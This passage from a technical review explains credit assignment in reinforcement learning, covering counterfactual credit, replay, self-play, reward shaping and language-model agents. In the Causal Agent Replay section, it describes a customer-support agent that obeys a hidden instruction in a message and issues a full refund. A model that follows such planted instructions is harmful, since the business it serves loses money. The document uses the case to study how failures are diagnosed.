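| Paddle freezes early (*L* = 4), large noise (κ = 1.5) | Learned well | Almost completely failed |
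| Paddle never freezes (*L* = 40), large noise | Learned well | Competitive |
| Small noise (κ = 0.5), nearly every *L* | Behind | Best |

The actor-critic method, which uses a learned value function and generalized advantage estimation, also learned faster and scored higher than the hindsight method in Lunar Lander. In this standard test, the agent gets frequent rewards for its speed, tilt and contact with the ground. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that so many factors affect each reward that the hindsight model can't identify which action was responsible. The model also has to relearn its probabilities whenever the policy changes, so it can't make much use of old episodes.

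### Separating skill from luck

Hindsight probabilities describe how an action affects results on average, but not what would have happened in one particular game if the player had chosen differently and everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* addresses this with a *structural causal model*, in which each state, action and reward is a fixed function of what came before it and a random number. To test a decision, the program keeps the random numbers consistent with the observed episode, changes the action and recomputes what follows.

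One such model of the door draws *u* uniformly between 0 and 1. A player with the key wins if *u* is below 0.9, and a player without it wins if *u* is below 0.1. If a player wins without the key, *u* must have been below 0.1, so the player would also have won with the key, and leaving the key gets zero credit. If a player wins with the key, there is a 1/9 chance that *u* was below 0.1 and the player would have won without it, so taking the key gets a credit of 8/9.

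The paper instead assumes that the random numbers for different states and actions are independent. If the changed action leads to a different state, the program draws new random numbers. The table gives the credit for each choice relative to the other, with the key recorded in the state.

| Episode | Same luck at the door | Fresh luck at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, wins | +0.89 | +0.9 |
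| Takes the key, loses | 0 | −0.1 |
| Leaves the key, wins | 0 | +0.1 |
| Leaves the key, loses | −0.89 | −0.9 |
| Average after taking the key | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Average after leaving the key | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Both models give every combination of choice and result the same probability, so no number of recorded games could show which is right. They assign the same credit on average but different credit in single games. Whether a particular loss was bad luck therefore depends partly on how the designer models luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* acknowledges this, noting that any task has a representation that satisfies its assumption.

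The average is enough for training. The method divides the difference between the observed return and a counterfactual return among all the actions, and uses the shares as rewards. In the paper's branching task, the last action before the coin toss correctly gets zero credit. Of the existing methods compared in the paper, only the ordinary advantage also gives that action zero. The redistribution provably keeps the best policy unchanged, but computing the shares requires a way to simulate what would have followed a different action.

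### Restored states and text histories

A program that can save and restore the environment can use a simpler test. It restores the exact state, takes one action, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times, then does the same with the alternative action. Each run gives an independent sample of *Q*(*s*, *a*) or *Q*(*s*, *a'*), so the difference between the two averages is an unbiased estimate of counterfactual credit. This holds if the saved copy includes everything that affects later events, and if the policy and scoring are the same in both sets of runs.

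An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 16 runs of each action in the key-and-door game, the estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.11. If a decision changes the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.55, it takes about 800 runs of each action to reduce the standard error to 0.025.

Agents built on language models usually leave a written record of their actions and observations, and rereading it is much easier than restoring a state. But the record may not show even whether a choice deserves positive or negative credit. Suppose two kinds of lock look the same. On the ordinary kind, using the key raises the chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.9. On the other, the key jams the mechanism and lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.1. Two players can have identical records up to the choice of the key, yet the correct credit is +0.8 for one and −0.8 for the other. A method that reads only the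 record must assign both the same credit, so it gets the sign wrong for at least one of them.

The average over both locks can still be useful. If the agent sees only the text, it can't choose differently for the two locks, so it can use the average to pick the choice that is better overall. But an average estimated from recorded play can be wrong if the players knew more than the record shows. Suppose that taking the key raises the chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.4 on stiff locks and from 0.7 to 0.9 on loose ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. The players can feel which kind they have, and they take the key 90% of the time for stiff locks and 10% of the time for loose ones. Players with the key then win 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, and players without it win 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 65% of the time. Taking the key therefore appears to lower the chance of winning by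 20 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 20.

COCOA avoids this problem when its state is complete, because the state then includes anything that could influence both the action and the reward. Meulemans and colleagues show that, in this case, COCOA's contributions equal the effects of intervening on the action.

### Decisions that matter only together

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay to find which step caused a language-model agent to fail. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund the customer, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issued the harmful refund, but the agent had decided on it one step earlier. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models read transcripts of agent failures, and the best method picked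 the right step only about 14% of the time.

His tool goes back to one step, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs. A developer can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from that step on.

Choosing again at one step also means choosing again at all the later ones, which can make an irrelevant early step look important. Suppose the player greets a guard and then leaves the key, and the door opens only with the key. Replaying from either the greeting or the choice of key leads to a win half the time, because both give the player another chance to take the key. Replaying from the corridor later on never leads to a win. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, and here it correctly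 picks the choice of key.

The rule suits environments that respond predictably, like the simulated tools in Shah's demonstrations. With the original door, which lets one player in ten through without a key, replaying from the corridor would also turn a tenth of the failed runs into successes. With enough replays, that difference would be statistically clear, and the rule would pick a step after the choice of key.

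Testing one step at a time also overstates the combined effect of two decisions when a failure requires both to go wrong. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again. Redoing one step while the other stays wrong lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but redoing both steps has an effect of only 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

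The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, averages each step's effect over every order in which the steps could be fixed in place. Let *v* be the chance of failure when the program keeps certain steps as they were and redoes the others. It is 0.09 with neither step kept, 0.3 with one kept and 1 with both kept. Each step's share is therefore

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

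and the two shares add up to 0.91. In Shah's test of this case, the tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for a third step that had no effect.

The same calculation works for the task with two hooks, in which the player must take exactly one key. When both choices are random, the player wins half the time. Fixing either choice alone doesn't change this, but fixing both at a winning combination means the player always wins. Each choice therefore adds 0 if fixed first and 0.5 if fixed second, so it gets ½ × (0 + 0.5) = 0.25, whereas the best sum of separate rewards for each choice gave them nothing.

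Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every combination of steps, about a million for a run of 20 steps. Shah's tool instead samples random orders and reports confidence intervals. He checked it against small artificial models with known causes. He excludes real tools with lasting side effects because a program can't undo them, for example by taking back a refund that has been sent.

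### A replay audit in ALFWorld

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) tested how reliable replay is as a standard for judging other credit scores. The study used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. It took 172 turns from recorded runs of a 7-billion-parameter agent and ran 27,520 continuations from them. It divided these into two independent banks, each with 16 continuations for every action it compared.

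Credits from the two banks had a Pearson correlation of 0.736, which measures how closely the numbers follow a straight line. Their Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranking of the turns, was 0.330. A few decisive turns could produce this gap. Suppose that in one turn in ten, the success rate is 0.9 after one action and 0.1 after another, giving a credit of 0.8. In the other turns, the success rate is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so the credit is zero. With 16 continuations per action, two banks would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.66 and a Spearman correlation of about 0.27. The decisive turns would stand out in both banks, but the ranking of the others would be random. A credit score whose ranking differs from one bank's might therefore be no worse than the other bank.

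Zhang also tested whether credit scores help rescue failed runs. For 30 failures, Zhang used a score to choose the turn to return to and the first bank's results to choose a different action there. In the second bank, these new actions succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than repeating the original action at the same turn. But part of that gain could come from trying a better action at almost any turn. The score's advantage over randomly chosen turns, with actions chosen by the same rule, was 3.33 points. The score may still help, but 30 failures were too few to distinguish that advantage from zero.

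A short training test was also inconclusive. Zhang continued training a separate 1.5-billion-parameter agent, with and without information about how the episode ended in its credit score. The version with that information was 1.56 points ahead of the other after three updates and 1.56 points behind after six. In 89 of the 96 groups of attempts it trained on, every attempt had earned the same reward, so the hindsight score had few chances to make a difference.

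## Credit in games against an opponent

A replay test changes one decision and keeps the rest of the environment fixed. In a game, the environment includes an opponent, who may play differently once the agent's policy changes. A sequence of moves that used to win can therefore start to lose, even though the rules are the same.

In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The key-and-door game becomes zero-sum with an opponent who can bar the door and gets a reward of 1 whenever the player loses. The opponent can't see whether the player has the key, and the player can't see whether the door is barred. If the door is unbarred, the player wins with probability 0.9 with the key and 0.1 without it, as before. If it is barred, these two probabilities are swapped. The two rewards add up to 1, and subtracting ½ from each makes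 the sum zero without affecting any decision.

If the opponent bars the door with probability *q*, the player wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8*q* after taking the key and 0.1 + 0.8*q* after leaving it.

| How often the opponent bars | Wins with K | Wins with N | Credit for K relative to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 10% | +0.80 |
| 10% | 82% | 18% | +0.64 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 30% | 70% | −0.40 |
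| Always | 10% | 90% | −0.80 |

The sequence K-C-D is the same in every row. A longer window of the player's own states wouldn't help, because none of those states contains the opponent's policy.

Suppose the agent learns from games against an opponent who bars 10% of the time. K wins 82% of those games, so any accurate method of assigning credit will favour K, as would a search for winning patterns in the records. The agent learns to take the key every time. The opponent can then win more often by barring every time, and if it does, the agent's win rate falls to 10%. The credit of +0.64 was correct for how the opponent played in the recorded games, but it did not reflect how the opponent would respond to the agent's new policy.

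### Equilibrium and exploitability

A *best response* is the policy that does best against a given opponent. Two policies form a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other, so that neither side can gain by changing alone. If the player takes the key with probability *p*, the chance of winning is

$$V(p,q) = 0.5 - 1.6\,(p - 0.5)(q - 0.5)$$

If either side mixes equally (*p* or *q* is 0.5), the last term is zero whatever the other side does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both sides to mix equally, and the player then wins half the time.

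At this equilibrium neither choice gets any credit, since K and N both win 50% of the time, but how often the player makes each choice still matters. If the player drifts to taking the key 60% of the time, the results don't change as long as the opponent keeps barring half the time. However, an opponent who notices can bar every time and win 58% of the games. Leaving the key half the time gives the opponent nothing to exploit, but comparing K with N against the current opponent can't reveal this.

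*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a set of fighting games for testing competitive agents, measures this weakness as *exploitability*, the amount by which a best-responding opponent does better than it would at equilibrium. In the key-and-door game, exploitability is 0.8 × |*p* − 0.5|, which is 0.08 for a player who takes the key 60% of the time and 0.4 for one who always takes it. In larger games nobody can calculate the best response, so researchers hold the agent's policy fixed, train a second agent to beat it, and report how often the second agent wins.

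### Self-play

In *self-play*, an agent trains against itself or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The credit for each move therefore keeps changing.

Suppose the player and the opponent both learn by policy gradient, and at first the player takes the key slightly more than half the time and the opponent bars slightly less than half the time. Taking the key earns the player credit, so the player does it more. Barring then earns the opponent credit, and once the opponent bars more than half the time, leaving the key becomes the better choice. The player switches, the opponent stops barring, and both return to where they started. With very small steps, the two policies circle the equilibrium without approaching it, even though each update correctly follows the credit at that moment.

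Averaging helps here because the player's parameter, averaged over a full circle, is the value that gives even odds. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, kept a running average of their network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint of three large runs, by 65 Elo points on average. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games.) They suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and retains skills against opponents that the latest network no longer plays.

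Many systems instead keep a pool of opponents. *Fictitious self-play* picks opponents evenly from all earlier versions of the agent. DeepMind's league for its *StarCraft II* program AlphaStar also contained *exploiters*, agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. If half of the pool always bars and half never does, the average credit for the key is zero, which removes the incentive to take it every time.

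### A bonus that changes the equilibrium

Suppose a designer adds a bonus *b* each time the player takes the key. If the door is barred, taking the key earns 0.1 + *b* and leaving it earns 0.9. If the door is unbarred, taking the key earns 0.9 + *b* and leaving it earns 0.1. Once *b* exceeds 0.8, taking the key is better in both cases, so it is the *dominant* choice in the shaped game. The player then always takes the key, the opponent always bars the door, and the player wins one game in ten while collecting more reward than without the bonus.

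A smaller bonus also moves the equilibrium. The player is willing to mix only if both choices earn the same, which requires

$$q = 0.5 + \frac{b}{1.6}$$

With *b* = 0.4, the opponent bars 75% of the time. The player still mixes equally, because the opponent's reward hasn't changed and only an even mix keeps the opponent indifferent. The player's bonus therefore changes only the opponent's behaviour. Subtracting the bonus from the opponent's reward would keep the game zero-sum but wouldn't restore the original equilibrium, because the opponent can't influence whether the player takes the key.

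*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example of a game that is not zero-sum. Each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If each player instead receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The designer may want that result, but the change creates a different game. In a zero-sum game, the same change would give both players a reward of zero whatever they did.

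### What potential-based shaping preserves with several players

Shaping a single agent's rewards by the change in a potential leaves its best policy unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent proofs to several agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, showed that when the players' rewards need not add up to zero, the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original, even if each player has its own potential. They also proved a converse like the single-agent one, that if the added rewards aren't potential-based, there may be some game in which they turn a policy that isn't an equilibrium into one.

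The proof fixes every other player's policy. The remaining player then faces an ordinary environment, where the single-agent theorem applies, so its best responses stay the same. This holds for every player and every set of opposing policies. Since an equilibrium is a set of policies that are best responses to one another, the equilibria also stay the same. In the adversarial key-and-door game, a potential of 1 for holding the key adds 1 to the player's reward at the start and subtracts it at the end, so the payoffs don't change and both sides should still mix equally.

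*ARMS* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any new rewards that preserve each player's ranking of complete episodes, provided that nothing in the game happens by chance. The argument fails with chance because average rewards depend on the size of each reward, not just the ranking. Suppose a loss is worth 0, a draw 0.4 and a win 1. A gamble that wins half the time and otherwise loses averages 0.5, so it is better than a certain draw. If the designer lowers the reward for a win to 0.7, the three results keep their ranking, but the gamble averages 0.35 and the draw becomes better.

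### Which equilibrium learning reaches

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will learn. Suppose two partners each choose a door to push. Each earns 1 if both push the left door, 0.5 if both push the right door, and nothing if they choose differently. Both pushing left and both pushing right are equilibria, because a partner who switches alone earns nothing.

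Suppose two partners get a reward of 1 each if both go left, 0.5 each if both go right, and 0 otherwise. Early in training, each goes right 80% of the time, so going left yields 0.2 on average and going right yields 0.4. Both therefore learn to go right. Add a potential of 0.3 for standing at the left door, and a learner whose estimates don't yet include the later subtraction of this bonus estimates 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, so it starts going left. If both partners do this, they reach the outcome worth 1 each. The same potential at the right door would have kept them at 0.5. Both outcomes are equilibria with or without the shaping.

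Devlin and Kudenko note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that, with several agents, shaping can improve the final joint policy as well as speed up learning. It can't improve the final result for a single agent that already finds the best policy. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* explains that, in theory, the shaping affects only how the agents explore. The study tested three shaping schemes in a simulated football exercise, including one that encouraged teammates to keep their distance.

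Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, note that the potential is hard to choose. The ideal potential is a state's value, which in a game with several players depends on everyone's policy. In the adversarial key-and-door game, holding the key is worth 0.82 if the opponent bars 10% of the time and 0.1 if the opponent always bars. A potential fitted to the first opponent preserves the equilibrium, but against the second it will mislead a learner that counts only immediate rewards.

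A player's expected result is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, so it matters less which one the players reach. But they may not reach any, as with the circling learners. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a class of games in which agents that follow their own policy gradients converge to an equilibrium at a good rate. The class includes games with one reward for everyone, and games where each agent's reward is a shared part plus a part that depends only on its own action. The adversarial key-and-door game fits neither description, because the players' interests are opposed and the key's value depends on what the other side does.

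### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from self-play with no reward except the final result. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the basic design of chess programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead, and an evaluation function gives each position a score. In AlphaZero, a neural network supplies the evaluation. For each position it outputs an expected result *v*, between −1 and 1, and a probability *p_a* for each legal move *a*. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimizes

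$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here *z* is the final result for the side to move (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and *π_a* is the share of the search that went to move *a*.

The first term labels every position in a game with the final result. In the chess game lost by a blunder on move nineteen, all forty positions in which the loser was to move get the label −1, including the eighteen before the blunder. This is undiscounted Monte Carlo learning, and for a single game it is as crude as blaming every move equally. But the label trains only an estimate of the position's value. Over tens of millions of games, sound positions occur in wins as well as losses, and the estimate settles near the average result.

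The second term gives credit to moves without using the result of the game. Before each move in training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that have scored well so far, or that the network gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses this evaluation to update the average score of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the other side. After a few simulations in which the opponent takes the knight, the blunder has a low average, and later simulations mostly avoid it. If 600 of the 800 simulations go to the best move and 8 to the blunder, the training targets for those moves are 75% and 1%. The network therefore learns to avoid the blunder even if the agent goes on to win.

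Search therefore compares a decision with its alternatives, as replay from a saved state does, but within the program's own model of the game. It also tests each move against strong replies, because the program chooses the opponent's simulated moves in the same way as its own, so a trap that works only on weak players gets little credit.

This approach needs the rules of the game and a position that both sides can see. In the adversarial key-and-door game, the state "has the key" has no fixed value for a search to find, because its value depends on how often the opponent bars the door, which in turn depends on how often the player takes the key. A search that always picked the higher-scoring move would also be predictable, and the opponent could exploit it.

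### OpenAI Five's hand-designed rewards

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2* in 2019. *Dota 2* is a team game with hidden information, and a match involves about 20,000 decisions per player, compared with about forty in a typical game of chess. OpenAI trained the agents with PPO, rewarding them throughout the match for gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings, and penalizing them when their characters died. Straka and colleagues note that the agents played against a pool of past versions as well as the current one.

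OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each agent's to keep the game zero-sum, which removed any incentive for the two teams to collect gold peacefully together. This didn't make the shaped game equivalent to the original, for the same reason that subtracting the key bonus from the opponent's reward doesn't. If gold earns a fixed reward, a team may prefer a strategy that collects more gold but wins slightly less often. The designers had to use their knowledge of what usually leads to a win to choose weights that made this unlikely.

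OpenAI Five showed that dense rewards could accompany play at the highest level, but not that such play required them.

### Generals.io with and without shaping

Generals.io allows a more direct comparison. Two players move armies around a grid, capture territory that produces more troops, and try to take each other's base. Each player sees only the squares next to their own. Self-play games average about 730 turns.

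An earlier agent by Straka and Schmid learned first from expert games and then from self-play with potential-based shaping. It beat a version trained without shaping in 71.9% of games. They reported that self-play without shaping had settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit.

Straka and colleagues then trained a new agent with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward in between. This was enough for strong play, even over hundreds of turns. The agent used no human games and played only against its current self. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings of the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and the earlier agent trained with shaped rewards 22–1, with the one loss due to a connection failure.

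On a full-size map, an untrained agent moving at random almost never finds the enemy base, so it has too few wins to learn from. To help it explore, Straka and colleagues started with the two bases 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them further apart in five stages, up to 17 to 28 squares. Training advanced a stage when the agent won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

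The agent used generalized advantage estimation with no discounting and λ = 0.9, so a trace shrinks to almost nothing within a hundred turns. In such long games, the final result can reach an early move only through the value network's estimates of the positions in between. This can work despite the short trace because the network's input shows both sides' total troops and territory, recent changes in them, and a memory of what the agent has discovered, much as the sign on the door showed whether the player had the key.

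Most turns also deserved little credit, because in many positions the outcome was already settled and the estimated advantages were close to zero. Training on only the steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, reduced the computation per iteration. After 24 hours, the runs that kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of those that kept every step. All the runs learned about equally fast per game turn, so the gain came from saving computation.

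To measure the effect of shaping on its own, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents, four with each reward, on the same schedule of distances between bases. The potential compared the two sides' armies, *a* and *a'*, and territories, *l* and *l'*:

$$\Phi = 0.3\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}\right) + 0.3\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}\right)$$

where clip limits each ratio to between −1 and 1. An agent with 1.6 times the troops and 1.3 times the territory of its opponent has the maximum potential, 0.6. The potential drops to zero at the end of the game, so the equilibria are unchanged.

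| Training | Average lead of the shaped agents | Share of direct games they won |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 hours | 150 Elo | 75% |
| 48 hours | 90 Elo | 65% |

Shaping was slightly behind for the first 1,500 iterations and then pulled well ahead. Each run with shaping was paired with a run without it that started from the same random seed, and by 48 hours the results differed greatly between pairs. The two agents were nearly level in two pairs (+2 and −1 Elo), while the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 Elo in the other two. Straka and colleagues suggest that the lead would shrink further with more training, as the shaping theorem would also suggest, and their final agent trained on roughly ten times as many turns. Four pairs are too few to show whether the lead would disappear.

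A ladder measures an agent's results only against the people and programs on it, so first place doesn't prove that the agent is hard to exploit. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which specially trained adversaries beat Go programs stronger than any human.

### Move-level rewards in Connect Four

*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards for individual moves in Connect Four, where players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row. In one experiment, all agents received the same reward for the final result. Some also received a reward for each move, based on a set of tactical rules, and others received these move rewards with the sign reversed. The table gives each agent's wins out of 60 games.

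| Training run | Final result only | With move rewards | With reversed move rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 27 | 3 |
| All games | 57.2% | 46.7% | 2.8% |

Reversing the move rewards made the agents lose almost every game, although winning still earned as much as before, so the agents were clearly learning from the move rewards. But the rewards with the intended sign didn't help. The evidence that those rewards did harm is weak, because there were three runs and one was a tie.

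A move that lets the opponent win on the next turn should be penalized only if another available move would have prevented that win. If every available move allows it, the choice made no difference and its advantage is zero. Luan and colleagues listed every possible next position and found that their original tactical rules had penalized some moves that had no better alternative. Among 9,954 stored moves, the corrected rules identified 3,444 avoidable mistakes and 471 losses that no move could have prevented.

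In other runs, a language model had scored the moves. Its scores agreed with the corrected rules on whether a move was good, bad or neutral in about 80% of cases, but it gave positive scores to 556 of the avoidable mistakes. The scores reached the agents only when a position exactly matched a stored one, which happened in 34% of lookups for the conventional agents. When Luan and colleagues retested conventional agents from ten training runs, the groups with and without the language model's rewards each won 133 of 200 games. This equal result could mean that the rewards were useless or that the agents rarely received them.

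### Dense rewards in fighting games

Li and colleagues report the opposite experience from Generals.io. In *Street Fighter II*, their agents couldn't learn to play well from a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each bout. They therefore trained with a reward for damage. With *HP* for a fighter's remaining health, agent *i* receives

$$r_{i,t} = \alpha\big[\,w\,(HP_{-i,t-1} - HP_{-i,t}) - (HP_{i,t-1} - HP_{i,t}) + \text{bonus}\,\big]$$

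where −*i* is the opponent, α sets the overall scale, and *w* sets how much damage dealt counts relative to damage taken. The bonus comes at the end and depends on who won and by how much.

For *Street Fighter II*, *w* is 3. If both fighters lose 10 points of health in an exchange, each gets a reward of 30 − 10 = 20 before scaling. The game is no longer zero-sum, and both sides can gain from trading blows. The damage terms equal the change in a potential, the agent's own health minus three times its opponent's. But the program doesn't set that potential to zero when the bout ends, and it leaves out the discount factor, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent might prefer a style that wins less often but by a larger margin, unless the bonus for winning outweighs the difference.

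Li and colleagues chose the reward so that the better of two fighters would also have the higher expected reward. This makes the reward a reasonable way to rank two fighters, but each agent's best response may differ from its best response under the win/loss reward.

The resulting agents remained easy to exploit. For each of five self-play methods, Li and colleagues trained a new opponent against a fixed copy of the best agent, and these opponents won between 88% and 100% of bouts on average. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently by simply combining defense with low kicks. These tests don't show whether the dense reward made the agents exploitable, because every agent trained with it.

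Scale may partly explain the difference from Generals.io. The Generals.io agent trained on about 40 billion turns, while the longest run in *FightLadder* lasted about 700 million steps. The Generals.io agent also received a compact description of the board, while the *FightLadder* agents had to learn from images of the screen.

Bairamian and colleagues compared several rewards in *For Honor*, a sword-fighting game, and tried taking the dense reward from the opponent instead of a designer. They trained a league of main agents and exploiters. Every main agent learned from wins and losses alone, and only the exploiters' rewards differed. An exploiter trains against a frozen main agent, which already has an estimate *Q_j* of how well it is doing. After each of its own actions, the exploiter receives

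$$R_i(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q_j(s_{t+1},a)$$

The second term applies only until the game ends. It rewards the exploiter when the main agent's estimate of its own position falls, so the exploiter can learn that an early move was good before seeing the final result. This reward may change the exploiter's best policy, but the exploiter only has to find weaknesses quickly.

In 24 hours, these exploiters found 11 successive counter-strategies in each of three runs. Exploiters given a hand-made bonus for landing hits, or a penalty for taking them, found at most 9, and those given only the final result found fewer. Bairamian and colleagues then played the best main agents from the four leagues against one another, with 1,000 duels per pair. The agent trained against the new exploiters won 80% of its duels with the agent from the league without dense rewards, and 66% and 70% of its duels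 with the other two. The agent from the league with the bonus for landing hits also beat the agent from the league without dense rewards, 76% to 24%, but the agent from the league with the penalty for taking hits lost to it, 33% to 67%.

The quality of the opponent's estimate limits how well the method works. In Connect Four, Bairamian and colleagues took the estimate from a program that looked only three moves ahead. Agents that used it alongside the final result learned faster than agents without it. An agent that relied on the estimate alone hardly ever won. In the adversarial key-and-door game, the opponent can't see the key, so its estimate would be the same after K and after N. The exploiter would learn nothing about the key until the game was over.

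## Credit for turns and tokens in language-model agents

A language-model agent makes decisions at two levels, turns and tokens. In each *turn*, it writes a response that ends in an action, such as a search or a click, and the environment returns an observation. The model chooses each token of the response based on everything before it. The reward usually comes once, after the last turn, so a credit assignment method has to determine which turns, and which tokens within them, affected the result.

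Suppose a language model plays the key-and-door game in text. Its first response has ten tokens. The fifth is either "take" or "leave", and the other nine make no difference. If the model writes "take", the whole turn has an advantage of +0.4. The fifth token also has an advantage of +0.4, and each of the other tokens has an advantage of 0.

Real episodes are much longer. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a model solving an easy maths problem writes about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on the 2025 AIME competition. Agents commonly take 10 to 100 turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. They averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software.

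The survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 56 propose new ways to assign credit. Of these, 21 deal with reasoning, 31 at least partly with agents acting in an environment, and 4 with several agents. Their methods include running new continuations from intermediate points, dividing the reward by Shapley value, training models to score steps, and reassessing actions in hindsight. The survey examined 42 papers in full. The most common difficulty, which 32 of them addressed, was that intermediate steps are hard to check. These 42 papers weren't a random sample, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

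### Why training still scores whole episodes

Treating each token as a separate action doesn't improve credit assignment by itself. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) shows that when the only reward comes at the end, the rewards from any token onwards add up to the reward for the whole answer. The policy gradient is therefore the same whether the answer counts as one action or thousands. If each token had its own reward, the gradient would be less noisy, because each token's contribution could leave out earlier rewards, which the token couldn't have affected.

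Jang explains that language-model developers score whole answers because token rewards are hard to compute and often measure the wrong thing. Passing tests, for instance, is a property of the finished program. He also argues that the noise can grow with the square of the answer's length, because the updates for different tokens may be correlated. But for a single reward between 0 and 1, the earlier bound for the plain policy gradient grows only in proportion to length.

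Whole-episode scores are least useful at the start of training. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, so it provides no learning signal about the task if they all fail. An agent that succeeds 8% of the time will fail every attempt in a group of eight about half the time. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, found that every attempt failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on the household tasks of ALFWorld, and in 14 of the first 16 on the shopping site WebShop. The only training signal in those groups came from a small penalty for invalid actions.

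### VinePPO: continuing from an intermediate point

Repeated continuations, as in the replay tests described earlier, can also score steps during training. The program compares how often the model succeeds when it continues from just before a step and from just after it. With *M* continuations from a point *s*, and *Rₘ* for the result of each, the estimated value and the credit for a step are

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m, \qquad c_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

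*VinePPO* (2024) applied this approach to mathematical reasoning. It found that the *critic*, a second network that PPO normally trains to estimate values, performed poorly. Across several sets of maths problems, VinePPO consistently beat both ordinary PPO and methods that give every token the same credit.

In the key-and-door game, estimating the key's credit of +0.4 from 16 continuations at each point gives a standard error of about 0.15. A more precise estimate requires more continuations, and so more text. To score an answer of 20 steps of equal length, the model has to write 16 continuations from the start and 16 after each step except the last, which is about as much text as 170 complete answers.

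A mathematical solution can be resumed from the question and the text so far, but resuming an agent's run also requires the program to restore the environment. Even without an environment, feeding the text back into the model doesn't reproduce its internal state exactly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites evidence that this difference adds noise to token credit, and recommends repeating identical continuations to measure the noise.

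### VETTA: training a critic for both levels

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, keep the critic but train it to estimate two kinds of value. One output estimates the expected return before each response, and the other estimates it before each token. The program applies generalized advantage estimation to each series of values. It then combines them so that the turn's advantage sets the average credit for a response and the token advantages only move credit around within it:

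$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k} A^{\text{tok}}_{k,i}\right)$$

Here *k* indexes the turns, *j* indexes the tokens in a response of length *L_k*, and α is the weight on the token advantages. Chen and colleagues set both γ and λ to 1 for tokens.

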